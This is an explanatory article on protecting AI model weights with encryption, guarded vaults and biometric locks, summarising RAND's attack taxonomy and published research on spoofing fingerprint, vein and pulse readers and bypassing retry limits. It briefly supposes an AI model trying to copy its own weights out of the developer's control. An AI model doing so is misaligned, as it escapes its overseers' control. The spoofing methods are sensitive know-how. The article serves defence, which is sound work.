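# Physical Vaults and Biometric Locks for AI Model Weights

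## What the vault protects and from whom

A vault for AI model weights is guarded hardware that stores a trained AI model, or the key that decrypts it, and opens only after the right people have passed a set of checks. The weights are numbers, billions or even trillions of them in a large model, that a program adjusts during training until the model performs well. The developer then saves them as a file. The model also needs an architecture, a much smaller specification of how the numbers combine when the model runs. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model and change it.

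A vault suits model weights better than most of an AI company's other secrets because weights are a single digital object that a developer can lock away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques behind a model, which are held in code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a single conversation. A vault can't stop an engineer from sharing a training technique they remember.

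### Why a copy is enough

A thief who copies a weight file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months. Recovering the stolen drive achieves little, since the thief can make more copies.

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* starts by comparing the cost of training a model with the much lower cost of running one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and took thousands of years of processor time, spread over many processors. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief pays only the running cost, but also needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Sella Nevo,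 the study's first author, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that direct access to the weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more including talent and infrastructure.

Money may be the smaller part of the loss when a model is stolen. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor how customers use them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on weight security, points out that a thief can remove those safety measures. Theft also ends the developer's monitoring. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that use and misuse of openly released models are harder to monitor when people run the weights on their own machines than when they go through a developer's interface, and the same is true of stolen models. Guarding the remaining copies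 against theft is pointless once a model is public, and by 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### From a terabyte to 32 bytes

The size of the file follows from a multiplication:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with one trillion weights at eight bits (one byte) each takes up one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary pocket-sized portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second network connection would transfer it in about two and a quarter hours.

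A thief can make do with a smaller file. Models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which halves the file to 500 gigabytes, and RAND advises defenders to assume that the thief will take the four-bit version. Many large models also consist of sub-networks, called experts, only some of which process any given token. Part of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit file would be 125 gigabytes, about the storage of a basic phone. RAND advises treating the file as no more than a tenth of its full size.

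The size of the weights helps a defender who watches the network, because a terabyte leaving the building shows up in the traffic, but it doesn't help against somebody who walks out with a drive.

Encryption scrambles the weight file with a secret key, and the file is useless without that key. RAND calls for encryption of at least 256-bit strength from the second of its five security levels upwards. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, about thirty billion times smaller than the terabyte file, but it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many for anyone to find the right one by guessing. The developer can therefore keep the encrypted file on well-run servers and reserve the steel, guards and fingerprint readers for the device that holds the key.

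In this trade, the defender gives up the protection that the weights' size provides. According to RAND, many experts think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel (a signal such as power draw or radio noise that a machine gives off while it works), because side channels carry so little data. At 100 bits per second, a terabyte would take about 2,500 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take under three seconds. The thief would still need the encrypted file, so the developer has to protect that too.

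The scheme also assumes that no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere, such as a file left over from training or a researcher's temporary duplicate, because the vault would not protect it. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops.

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest, which is in storage; data in transit, which is moving between places; and data in use, which is in a computer's memory while the computer works on it. Encryption protects the first two well, but data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary processor needs unencrypted numbers to multiply them. Confidential computing, a family of processor features that isolate and encrypt data during computation, is meant to address this problem. In mid-2024, RAND described it as promising but not ready for production.

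A vault mostly protects data at rest, but customers query a commercial model at all hours, so working copies sit in the memory of many machines. Even RAND's strictest benchmark, which cuts weight storage off from every outside network, makes an exception for production use. A vault can completely guard only the weights that nobody is running, such as those of unreleased models, old versions and backups. For a model on sale, it can guard the key that each new machine needs before it starts running the model.

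### One opening, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to load a stored model onto a new machine. A custodian, a person authorized to help open the vault, presents a finger to a reader and perhaps gives a drop of blood to a second instrument. These identity checks compare each reading with a template, the stored mathematical summary of that person's trait. A liveness check then tests whether the trait comes from a living person at the sensor, since a rubber mould can also carry a fingerprint. The release rule may then require a quorum, such as any three of five custodians.

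The vault keeps the key in an enclosure with sensors that trigger the key's erasure (zeroisation) if somebody drills or pries at the case. Once enough custodians have passed the fingerprint check, the vault either releases the key or uses it internally to decrypt the weights. The key or the decrypted weights then cross the guarded site to the computer that runs the model. Once the weights are in use there, the fingerprint reader no longer protects them.

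An attacker does not have to follow this path. They can avoid the identity checks by cutting into the enclosure, or avoid every step before the computer by waiting there.

Proofs of identity come in three kinds, called factors: something a person knows (a password), something a person holds (a card or a hardware token), and something that is part of the person's body. Requiring two different kinds is safer than requiring one because an attacker has to steal each in a different way. If a deceptive email gets someone to reveal a password, the attacker still needs the card. The added protection depends on the type of second factor. Even RAND's lowest benchmark includes two factors, usually a password plus a code by text message or app, but RAND warns that slightly more advanced deception gets past the common versions. One criminal service that does this rents for $400 a month. RAND's next level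 therefore includes hardware keys, which resist such deception.

A fingerprint and a blood test are both biometrics, so together they provide only one kind of authentication factor. Adding the second test does make the vault less likely to accept a stranger. If each test wrongly accepted, say, one stranger in 10,000, and the errors were unrelated, the two together would accept one in 100 million. But an attacker who brings the right person to the sensor, willing or not, can pass both tests at once. If the same software acts on both results, an attacker who controls it can also bypass both. And the person can't replace a finger or a bloodstream after somebody has learned to copy it. Requiring a card kept in a safe across town, or a second custodian in another city, would force the attacker to carry out a separate operation.

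### RAND's map of attacks

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, or if experts judged that the vector was new but likely or that states already used it secretly.

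RAND groups the 38 into nine categories by technique. For a vault it is more useful to re-sort them by what the attacker must bring:

- Seven need somebody on the spot. They make up RAND's category of unauthorised physical access, which runs from dropping an infected USB stick in the car park to a military takeover of the building. (One of the seven, defeating electronic locks and cameras, is partly a hacking job.)
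- Five need the cooperation of a person or of the organisation: bribery, extortion, planting a spy among job applicants, gaining financial or legal leverage over the company, and getting its leaders to grant access.
- Twenty-three usually need neither. They exploit software flaws, stolen passwords, weaknesses in access control, careless configuration, stray copies, compromised suppliers and the AI software itself.
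- Three can go either way: reaching a network that has no outside connection, reading side channels, and eavesdropping.

This classification is approximate, since the 23 include tricking an employee into revealing a password, which needs the employee's unwitting help. The count also doesn't measure how often attackers use each technique. Still, three-fifths of the listed techniques require neither going near the building nor winning over a member of staff. A vault helps against some of these, since an intruder who copies an encrypted file without the key gains very little. It doesn't help against others, such as model extraction, in which the attacker works out weights from the model's answers to many queries, and distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on those answers, because neither requires access to the file. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible extraction is,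 with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

RAND also graded attackers by resources, into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) to match each. The grades span six orders of magnitude in money:

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | one, with limited expertise | days | $1,000 | SL1 |
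| OC2, professional opportunist | one, broadly capable | weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicate | ten professionals | months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC3, insider | far fewer resources, but real access | not specified | not specified | SL3 |
| OC4, ordinary state operation | 100 specialists | a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | SL5 |

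The claims for SL5 are weaker than those for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed far more about physical and human attacks than about hacking. This is a problem for vault designers, because the estimates are least reliable for burglary and bribery, the attacks against which a vault should matter most.

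Later work describes parts of the scale in more detail. In *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND lists 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible attack vectors and expects an organisation to need six to 12 months to put them in place. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the top level. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but she noted that they do not state their levels publicly.

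### Four attackers

Which part of a vault an attacker meets depends on how the attacker gets in, so ranking attackers by money and staff isn't enough to predict it. Attackers fall into four types by how they get in, and real operations combine these types. According to press reports that RAND cites, the planners of the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz, where he delivered the malicious software on a USB device.

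An outside burglar attacks the hardware in person, without authorisation or help from anyone who has it. The burglar may break in, carry the device away to work on it elsewhere, or pose as a custodian with a fake fingerprint. RAND's examples include a Chicago data facility where robbers incapacitated the guard and left with servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Even a burglar with little money may be working for a rich client, since a capable state can hire local criminals anonymously.

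A dishonest insider, such as a custodian or a technician who services the enclosure, already has some of the access that the vault restricts. A custodian passes the identity checks because their identity is genuine. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design.

A remote intruder works through the network or a supplier, without coming near the building. Because the intruder can't use the biometric reader, they attack the software that acts on its result, or ignore the vault and wait until the weights are in use. Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. But a model that tried to copy its own weights out would belong with the remote intruder here, since it would also be working through software.

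The coercer forces an authorised person to open the vault by threatening them or their family. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where somebody lives, so this takes less capacity than one might expect. Unless the release rule also requires another person, the coercer can get through even when the fingerprint, blood test and liveness check all work without error, because the custodian at the sensor is the right person and alive. The same is true of an insider who is a custodian.

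## The fingerprint check

A fingerprint reader compares the finger on its sensor with a template made earlier and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. It can't require an exact match, as a password check does, because two readings of the same finger always differ a little. The skin may be drier, or the person may press harder or put the finger down a few millimetres to the left. So the reader will sometimes accept a stranger and sometimes reject a custodian, and the people who set it up decide which mistake it makes more often.

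### From finger to decision

The fingerprint check starts with enrolment, in which an administrator establishes who the person is, the person puts a finger on the sensor, usually several times, and the software stores a template. Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey (2018), in *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System*, warn that a bribed administrator can enrol an outsider as a legitimate user, or loosen the settings so that a poor match gets through. They recommend that one department issue an identity card, another check the person's documents, and a third record the fingerprint. A vault's owner can easily divide the work this way because there are only a handful of custodians to enrol.

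At each later check the sensor captures a new image. An optical sensor photographs the fingertip. A capacitive sensor has a grid of tiny electrodes that respond more strongly where a ridge of skin touches than under the valley between two ridges. An ultrasonic sensor sends sound pulses at the finger and maps the echoes. The raw image then needs cleaning. *BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) describes how a phone removes the fixed pattern that its screen adds to the image, then checks for signs of a fake finger before comparing the print with the template.

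Traditional matching software thins each ridge to a line and marks the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. It records each minutia as three numbers, two for its position and one for the direction of the ridge there. The template is a list of these numbers, so it takes up far less space than a picture. The software aligns the new list with the stored one, scores how well they match, and accepts the person if the score reaches a set threshold.

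### Setting the threshold

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that the system wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. Suppose comparisons between strangers score 20 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 8. Comparisons of people with their own templates score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 12. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the curves overlap slightly, and the threshold cuts through the overlap:

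| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.6% | 0.04% |
| 40 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.009% (about 1 in 11,000) | 4.8% |

A university that records attendance by fingerprint can use a low threshold, but a vault needs a high one. Better sensors and software separate the two curves further, which lowers both error rates. According to Rane, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Secure Biometrics*, the limit on this improvement depends on how much fingerprints vary from person to person and on the noise in each measurement. They cite conventional systems that combine several matching programs and get both rates below 0.5% at the threshold where the two are equal.

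The FNMR matters more when a vault requires a quorum, because every custodian in the quorum must pass. If each custodian has a 5% chance of rejection, three custodians will all pass on the first try only 86% of the time. Another try fixes most of these failures. But a custodian with a burned fingertip will fail every time, so the vault needs a second enrolled finger or a spare custodian.

Measuring a very low FMR takes a lot of comparisons. Chen and He describe a common test for phones that uses 24 people, four fingers each and 50 images per finger. Comparing each finger's images with the templates of all the other fingers gives 456,000 comparisons, and a phone that meets the industry's usual limit of 1 in 50,000 may wrongly accept at most nine. These comparisons aren't independent, because they all come from the same 96 fingers. A vault's owner, with perhaps five custodians, can't check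 the FMR and has to rely on the manufacturer or a testing laboratory.

### Trying again

An FMR of 1 in 10,000 describes one comparison. A stranger who can try repeatedly, against a reader that several fingers can open, gets many comparisons:

chance that the reader accepts a stranger = 1 − (1 − FMR)^(n × m)

Here n is the number of tries and m is the number of enrolled fingers that the reader compares each try with. The term in brackets is the chance that one comparison correctly fails. The stranger stays out only if all n × m comparisons fail, and the formula assumes that they are independent. For an FMR of 1 in 10,000, it gives:

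| Tries | One enrolled finger | Five enrolled fingers | Ten enrolled fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

The retry limit provides most of the protection here. Without it, an attacker facing one enrolled finger has an even chance of passing the check after about 6,900 tries, which takes 19 hours at one try every ten seconds.

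The number of enrolled fingers is partly a design choice. If five custodians enrol two fingers each and the reader opens for any of them, m is ten. If a custodian first presents an ID card, the reader compares the finger only with that person's two, and the stranger's chance in five tries falls from 0.5% to 0.1%.

The formula's assumption that tries are independent is a rough one. It fits an attacker who uses a different print for each try. An attacker who presses the same finger five times gains much less, since a finger that has failed once will probably fail again. An attacker can also do better than the formula predicts by choosing prints that resemble those of many people.

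### NIST's rules

NIST, the US standards agency, writes the rules that federal agencies follow when they check who is logging in to their online services. A private vault doesn't have to follow them, but they make a sensible minimum. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that the earlier requirement was 1 in 1,000. The system must reach this rate for every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance, with one fixed threshold for everybody. NIST also recommends an FNMR below 5%.

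After five failures in a row, the reader must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 in a row, it must switch off biometric checks. Both limits double, to ten and 100, if the system has fake-finger detection that meets NIST's requirements. A stranger can make all 50 tries against one enrolled finger in less than half an hour and, by the formula above, has a 0.5% chance of getting in.

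These limits count consecutive failures, and the web edition of the rules, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, recommends resetting the count after a successful login. Suppose a technician who works near the vault tries four new prints every working day, and a custodian then opens the vault as usual. After 250 days, the technician has made 1,000 tries and has had a 9.5% chance of success without ever reaching the limit of five. A vault should therefore also keep a running total of failures over months, and someone should investigate each failure.

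The most important rule for a vault is that an agency may use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a card or hardware key. NIST's main reason is that the FMR leaves out deliberate impersonation. Laboratories measure it with what standards call zero-effort impostors, people who simply present their own finger. An attacker who has studied the victim will do at least as well, and Rane and colleagues state formally that the success rate of an attacker with inside knowledge is never lower than the ordinary false acceptance rate. If the FMR is 1 in 10,000, a deliberate attacker's chance of success is therefore at least 1 in 10,000.

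NIST also requires agencies to offer everyone a way to log in without a biometric. This makes sense for a public service, since some people have worn fingertips. In a vault, an alternative to the fingerprint check gives an attacker a second way in, and the attacker will choose whichever method is weaker.

### Cloned fingers

Attackers have been able to copy fingers for more than twenty years. In 2002, as Joshi and colleagues recount, Matsumoto and colleagues made gelatine fingers that 11 different fingerprint systems accepted. Members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, later photographed a fingerprint, made a latex sheet from the photo and used it to unlock an iPhone 5S.

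The results were more mixed in 2020, when Cisco Talos, a security research group, made fake fingers with 3D printing and fabric glue. According to Chen and He, Talos reported getting past eight of 13 devices within 20 attempts. Twenty attempts would trigger NIST's delays but stay well under its cap of 50. Chen and He add that such attacks take skill and a lot of work, since the attacker has to collect the victim's print and refine the copy. That difficulty protects an ordinary phone, but it is much less reassuring for a vault, because the weights are valuable enough for a thief to hire skilled people.

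The attacker needs a print to copy, but NIST says that biometric traits are not secrets and that anyone can take fingerprints from objects a person has touched. A custodian leaves them on cups, door handles and car doors, and sometimes on the reader itself. Joshi and colleagues list several simple ways people have made a sensor respond to the residue of the last finger. Chen, Yu and Zhai (2023) point out in *InfinityGauntlet* that the attacker needs at least one clear impression and that most phone screens have a coating that resists grease, which makes a usable print harder to get. But a patient attacker can spend months checking objects the custodian has touched for a clear print.

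An attacker can also use a stolen template to fake the original fingerprint. Phone makers describe their templates as irreversible, meaning that nobody can reconstruct the finger from them, but templates in the standard minutiae format are less secure. Joshi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Galbally and colleagues built fake fingertips from such templates, and more than 75% of the attempts with them succeeded.

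### After a leak

A copied fingerprint is harder to replace than a leaked password. A company whose password file leaks can tell everyone to choose new passwords, but a custodian can switch to another finger at most nine times, and someone who lifted one print from a glass may well have several.

Passwords are also safer than fingerprints if the stored data is stolen. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. At each login, the website hashes what the user types and compares the two hashes. Changing a single letter changes the hash completely. Rane and colleagues explain that ordinary hashing therefore doesn't work for fingerprints, because two readings of the same finger differ slightly and would produce unrelated hashes. The fingerprint reader has to store data that allows it to measure how similar two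 readings are, and that data could help a thief.

One partial remedy is cancelable biometrics, in which the system distorts the fingerprint data with a secret transformation at enrolment and stores only the distorted version. If that version leaks, the system's owner enrols the person again with a new transformation. Rane and colleagues note that such protections generally reduce accuracy somewhat, and NIST wrote in 2025 that their availability was limited. They also protect only the stored template. A good cast of the finger will still match, because the reader applies the new transformation to the cast as well.

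A vault's owner should therefore treat the custodians' fingerprints as public from the start, and rely on the card or hardware key to keep out anyone who has copied one. The owner can cancel and replace the card or key.

### Prints that match many people

An attacker may not need the custodian's print. *MasterPrint* (Roy, Memon and Ross, 2017) examines small sensors, such as those in phones, that read only part of the fingertip. Part of a print is less distinctive than the whole. The device also stores several partial impressions of each finger, so that the user doesn't have to place it the same way every time, and a new reading has to match only one of them. Some partial prints, which the paper calls MasterPrints, happen to match many people.

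In one result reprinted in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017), a single MasterPrint matched 1.4% of the stored impressions but 10.6% of the people in a system with a false match rate of 0.1% and 12 impressions per person. The formula for repeated tries, which treats the 12 comparisons as independent, predicts nearly 16% of people, so it somewhat overstates the share matched. ZME Science reports that artificial MasterPrints, given five tries, matched between 26% and 65% of users, depending on how many impressions the system stored.

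Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced complete fingerprint images in *DeepMasterPrints*. The earlier artificial MasterPrints were only lists of minutiae, which an attacker can't put on a sensor. The researchers trained a neural network to generate realistic fingerprint images from a hundred input numbers. A search program then varied those numbers over three days, keeping the ones whose images matched the most people in a training set. The researchers used a commercial matching program to test the resulting images on the other half of the dataset, which had 360 people with 12 partial prints each.

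| FMR setting | People matched by one DeepMasterPrint | People matched by a set of five earlier MasterPrints |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| 0.1% | 22.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The last row corresponds to NIST's current requirement. At that setting, a single image matched four of 360 people, about nine times as many as expected by chance with 12 impressions each, though four people is a small number to draw conclusions from. The images worked less well on matching programs other than the one that guided the search. At the same setting, they matched nobody on one and at most three people on another. The whole experiment took place in software, so it didn't test how well a physical copy would work on a sensor that looks for fakes.

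The set of five is more worrying, since NIST allows five tries before any delay. It matched 6.9% of the people, compared with the roughly 0.6% expected if the 60 comparisons had been independent.

A vault can avoid most of this risk because its sensor doesn't have to fit in a phone. In a sample of 800 full prints, Roy and colleagues found only one that worked as a MasterPrint, according to ZME Science. A master print is unlikely to work on a reader that captures the whole fingertip, stores few impressions and compares them only with the cardholder's template.

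### Getting round the retry limit

All the calculations so far assume that the fingerprint reader counts failed attempts correctly. Chen and He showed that many phones did not. They tested ten models from well-known makers and could make unlimited attempts on all eight that weren't iPhones.

The main flaw came from two features that are harmless separately. A phone takes several images during one press of the finger and records a failure only if none of them matches. If a technical error interrupts the press, the phone cancels the attempt without counting it. Chen and He caused an error on the last image of each press. The phone had already compared the earlier images by then, so it unlocked if one of them matched and otherwise recorded no failure. Four of the models had a second flaw. Even when locked after too many failures, they kept comparing prints in the background and finished sooner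 when they found a match. An attacker could learn from the timing which print would work and use it once the lockout expired.

To supply thousands of prints, Chen and He opened the phone and placed a circuit board between the fingerprint sensor and the processor. The equipment cost about $15. It fed stored images to the processor, so they needed no fake finger. The phone's software still checked each image for signs of a fake, so they used a neural network to make the images look as if they came from that phone's sensor. On a OnePlus 7 Pro, the one phone they attacked from start to finish, this check rejected none of the converted images. Of 200 converted prints that came from an enrolled finger, 71% unlocked the phone. For six models, they estimated that breaking in would take an average of 2.9 to 13.9 hours with one enrolled finger, and 40 minutes to 2.8 hours with the maximum number enrolled.

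The two iPhones resisted the attack much better. They allowed 15 attempts instead of five, but Apple encrypts the connection between sensor and processor, so Chen and He couldn't insert their images.

Chen then repeated the work with Yu and Zhai, this time measuring the speed of the attack. They fed 200,000 artificial fingerprints to a OnePlus 7 Pro at three per second, and repeated this 12 times for each setup. With one enrolled finger, the phone accepted 9.2 of the 200,000 on average, or one every two hours. With five enrolled fingers, it accepted 41.9, or one every 26 minutes. Five times as many fingers gave about 4.6 times as many false acceptances, close to what the formula predicts. The rate for a single finger, about 1 in 22,000, was more than twice the industry's limit of 1 in 50,000.

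Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, Vivo, OPPO and Samsung fixed the flaws the researchers reported to them, and Google tightened its requirements for Android phones. But after submitting their paper, Chen and colleagues found the main flaw again in a Motorola phone that went on sale in August 2022. Other mistakes in the surrounding software have turned up since. OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, lists an error in Android's biometric software that could have let an attacker who already had some access to the device enable fingerprint unlocking. The entry, dated March 2026, links to the fixes.

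A vault's designer can use most of the remedies from these two studies. Chen and colleagues recommend encrypting the connection between sensor and processor, limiting the number of cancelled attempts as well as failed ones, and making a match take exactly as long as a non-match. They also recommend moving the failure counter from the phone's main operating system into its trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the processor, so that an attacker who takes over the operating system can't reset the count.

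The vault also has advantages over a phone. The attack requires opening the device and leaving equipment attached for up to several hours, which guards and a tamper-detecting case should prevent. A vault may open only once a week, so it can have a stricter limit on failed attempts than people would tolerate on a phone they unlock dozens of times a day. The vault's owner can set the limit at three failures, including cancelled attempts, and require two other custodians to come in person before the reader works again.

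## Blood-based identity checks

A blood-based identity check sounds harder to cheat than a fingerprint check, because people leave fingerprints on things they touch, while their blood stays inside the body. The term can refer to four different methods. A vein reader uses light to map the vessels under the skin of a palm or finger, and a pulse reader uses light to record how the amount of blood in a fingertip or wrist rises and falls with each heartbeat. The other two methods need a drop of blood. A DNA instrument analyses the cells in the drop, and a blood-group test looks for certain molecules on the surface of those cells.

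### Vein patterns

Near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible range, passes some way into the hand. Spreeuwers, van der Grift and Normakristagaluh (2023), in *3D printed realistic finger vein phantoms*, explain that haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more of this light than the surrounding tissue does. Veins therefore show up as dark, slightly blurred lines in a near-infrared photograph.

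The vein reader lights the hand with near-infrared LEDs, photographs it, and crops the image to a standard area. Older software thins each vein to a line and records where the lines end or branch, as a fingerprint reader records minutiae. Newer software uses a neural network to turn the image into a list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to the template. In both cases, the owner sets the threshold for a match, as with fingerprints.

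Vein patterns also distinguish identical twins, which DNA can't do. According to Julian and starbug in *Venenerkennung hacken* ("Hacking vein recognition"), blood vessels form in the sixth week of pregnancy. Genes set their rough layout, but random processes determine the details.

Published accuracy figures for palm-vein readers vary enormously. Fujitsu, a pioneer of the technology, tested an early system on 1,400 palms from 700 people and reported a false acceptance rate of 0.5% and a false rejection rate of 1% (Fujitsu, 2003). For its PalmSecure reader, the company claims a false acceptance rate of about 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million. A buyer would find that hard to verify because, by a standard statistical rule, it takes about 30 million independent comparisons without a false match to be 95% confident that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or lower. Comparing every palm with every other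 would require about 7,750 palms to produce that many comparisons, and they wouldn't be independent.

Independent researchers get much worse results when they make the conditions harder. For *Video-Based Palm-Vein Authentication under Challenging Conditions*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) filmed the palms of 109 people when they were clean, warmed with a heat pad, sprayed with water, and smeared with soil, then tested 21 recognition programs on the videos. The average equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, was 4.11% for clean palms and 17.35% for dirty ones. The volunteers also tilted their hands by up to 60 degrees and moved them between 5 and 30 centimetres from the camera, so even the clean-palm test was harder than a check at a vault would be, where the owner can provide a hand rest and a sink.

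### Fake hands

Veins are harder to copy than fingerprints because they don't show in an ordinary photograph. They do show in a near-infrared photograph, though, and a vein scanner can't easily distinguish a print of one from a real hand. *On the Vulnerability of Finger Vein Recognition to Spoofing* (Tome, Vanoni and Marcel, 2014) describes a test in which an open-source finger-vein sensor accepted 86% of vein images printed on a commercial printer. *On the Vulnerability of Palm Vein Recognition to Spoofing Attacks* (Tome and Marcel, 2015) reports that a palm-vein system accepted 65% in a similar test.

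These tests began with images from a vein sensor, and an attacker would first have to get such an image. In December 2018, the German security researchers Jan Krissler (who uses the name starbug) and Julian Albrecht showed how to do this with an ordinary SLR camera. They removed its infrared filter and took 2,500 pictures over 30 days to get a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spoof biometric palm vein recognition system with inexpensive fake*. The camera worked from as far as five metres away. Krissler told Digital Trends that they adjusted the contrast, printed the veins on a standard laser printer, and covered the print with beeswax to imitate flesh. He said the dummies fooled the latest systems from Fujitsu and Hitachi, the two main manufacturers. Both companies declined to comment.

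According to Julian and starbug, an attacker could also get the pattern by intercepting the reader's data connection, reconstructing an image from a stolen template, or using a tiny Raspberry Pi camera. A camera near a door handle or washbasin would capture a custodian's hand every day.

Five years later, Spreeuwers and colleagues made fake fingers on a consumer 3D printer. They used green plastic for the bone and soft tissue, printing the bone less densely so that it let more light through, and grey plastic for the veins. In a university-built scanner, most comparisons between a fake and its original scored in the same range as comparisons between two scans of the original. The team copied only six fingers, all from one person. A guard beside the reader would also stop this version of the attack, because the fakes were visibly green cylinders.

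An attacker may be able to copy a palm without seeing the hand. In *EMPalm*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) picked up the radio noise that a palm reader's camera gives off while it sends an image to the processor, and reconstructed the palm from it. RAND's experts thought this kind of side channel too slow for stealing a full set of weights, but a palm image is much smaller, and the attack needed the signal from only one login, lasting less than half a second. On average, 65.3% of the reconstructed images fooled four recognition programs. For images from three commercial devices, the average was between 52.5% and 60.9%. These were research programs, so the results don't measure how often the manufacturers' own software would accept the images. An attacker at a real reader would also have to turn the image into a fake hand.

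With a directional antenna, the attack's success rate fell from 65% at ten centimetres to 43% at two metres and 10% at four. Wrapping the reader's data cable in copper mesh reduced the rate to about 21% at closer range. A vault's owner could both shield the cable and keep the reader well away from the nearest uncontrolled wall.

There are also vein images that match many people, like the master prints for fingerprint readers. *Analysis of Master Vein Attacks on Finger Vein Recognition Systems* (2022) reports that an older matching method, which many researchers still use as a baseline, accepted random artificial images more than 90% of the time, although they didn't look like veins. The same images almost never fooled a matcher based on a neural network.

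Manufacturers can add software to detect fakes, but it may work less well in a new room. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GBU-Palm*, trained four such programs on videos of real palms, printed palms and palms on screens. One of the better programs accepted 7.5% of the fakes in lighting used in training and 26.3% in other lighting. A vault's owner should therefore test a reader in the room where it will be installed.

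### The pulse waveform

Photoplethysmography (PPG) is the technique smartwatches use to measure heart rate. An LED shines into the skin, and a sensor measures how much light comes back or passes through. Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the small vessels, and the extra blood absorbs more light, so the signal traces a wave. The wave's shape differs somewhat between people, so software can use it to check identity. The software filters out noise from movement, extracts features of the wave's shape, and compares them with those in a stored template.

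Louisiana State University (LSU) announced a blood-based identity check in March 2026. It measures the pulse and doesn't map veins, although Griggs (2026), in *Truth in the Blood*, calls it a "vein-matching scanner" in the headline. The inventors built a wearable prototype for less than $50 and hope to license the method to a smartwatch maker. They also suggest using it to secure buildings and laboratories.

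The announcement describes the system as "as accurate as retinal or fingerprint scans" but gives no error rate. *Novel Robust Photoplethysmogram-Based Authentication* (Pu, Chacon and colleagues, 2022), published by the same inventors four years earlier, reports an equal error rate of 5.5% for a PPG system tested on data from 120 people. The announcement doesn't specify whether the two systems are the same. At the threshold that gives the 5.5% rate, the 2022 system would accept about one stranger in 18, while NIST's limit is one in 10,000. A stranger allowed five tries would have a nearly 25% chance of being accepted. The paper's published summary doesn't report how many custodians a stricter threshold would reject.

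Other published results are similar. *A Biometric Authentication Technique Using Smartphone Fingertip Photoplethysmography Signals* (2022) gives equal error rates of 2.42% and 5.90%. The pulse changes with exercise, stress, temperature and illness. In some experiments the equal error rate rose above 20% when the researchers compared recordings from different days, as a vault that opens once a week would have to do.

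The pulse's secrecy was supposed to make up for this, because for a long time nobody could record a pulse without touching the person. Now a video camera can do it, by picking up the very slight change in the colour of the face with each heartbeat. *Video is All You Need* (2022) describes the first attack on a PPG identity check that used only a high-definition video of the victim's face. In *Hiding Your Signals* (2022), an attack of this type succeeded 35% of the time. The system in *Biometric Authentication Based on Enhanced Remote Photoplethysmography Signal Morphology* (2024) uses the same kind of signal to identify people, recognising them from the pulse in a face video after removing the face's appearance. So a custodian who has given a filmed talk may already have published a usable recording of their pulse.

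On this evidence, a pulse reader is too unreliable to control who can open a vault. Its signal is more useful for checking that the finger on the sensor is alive.

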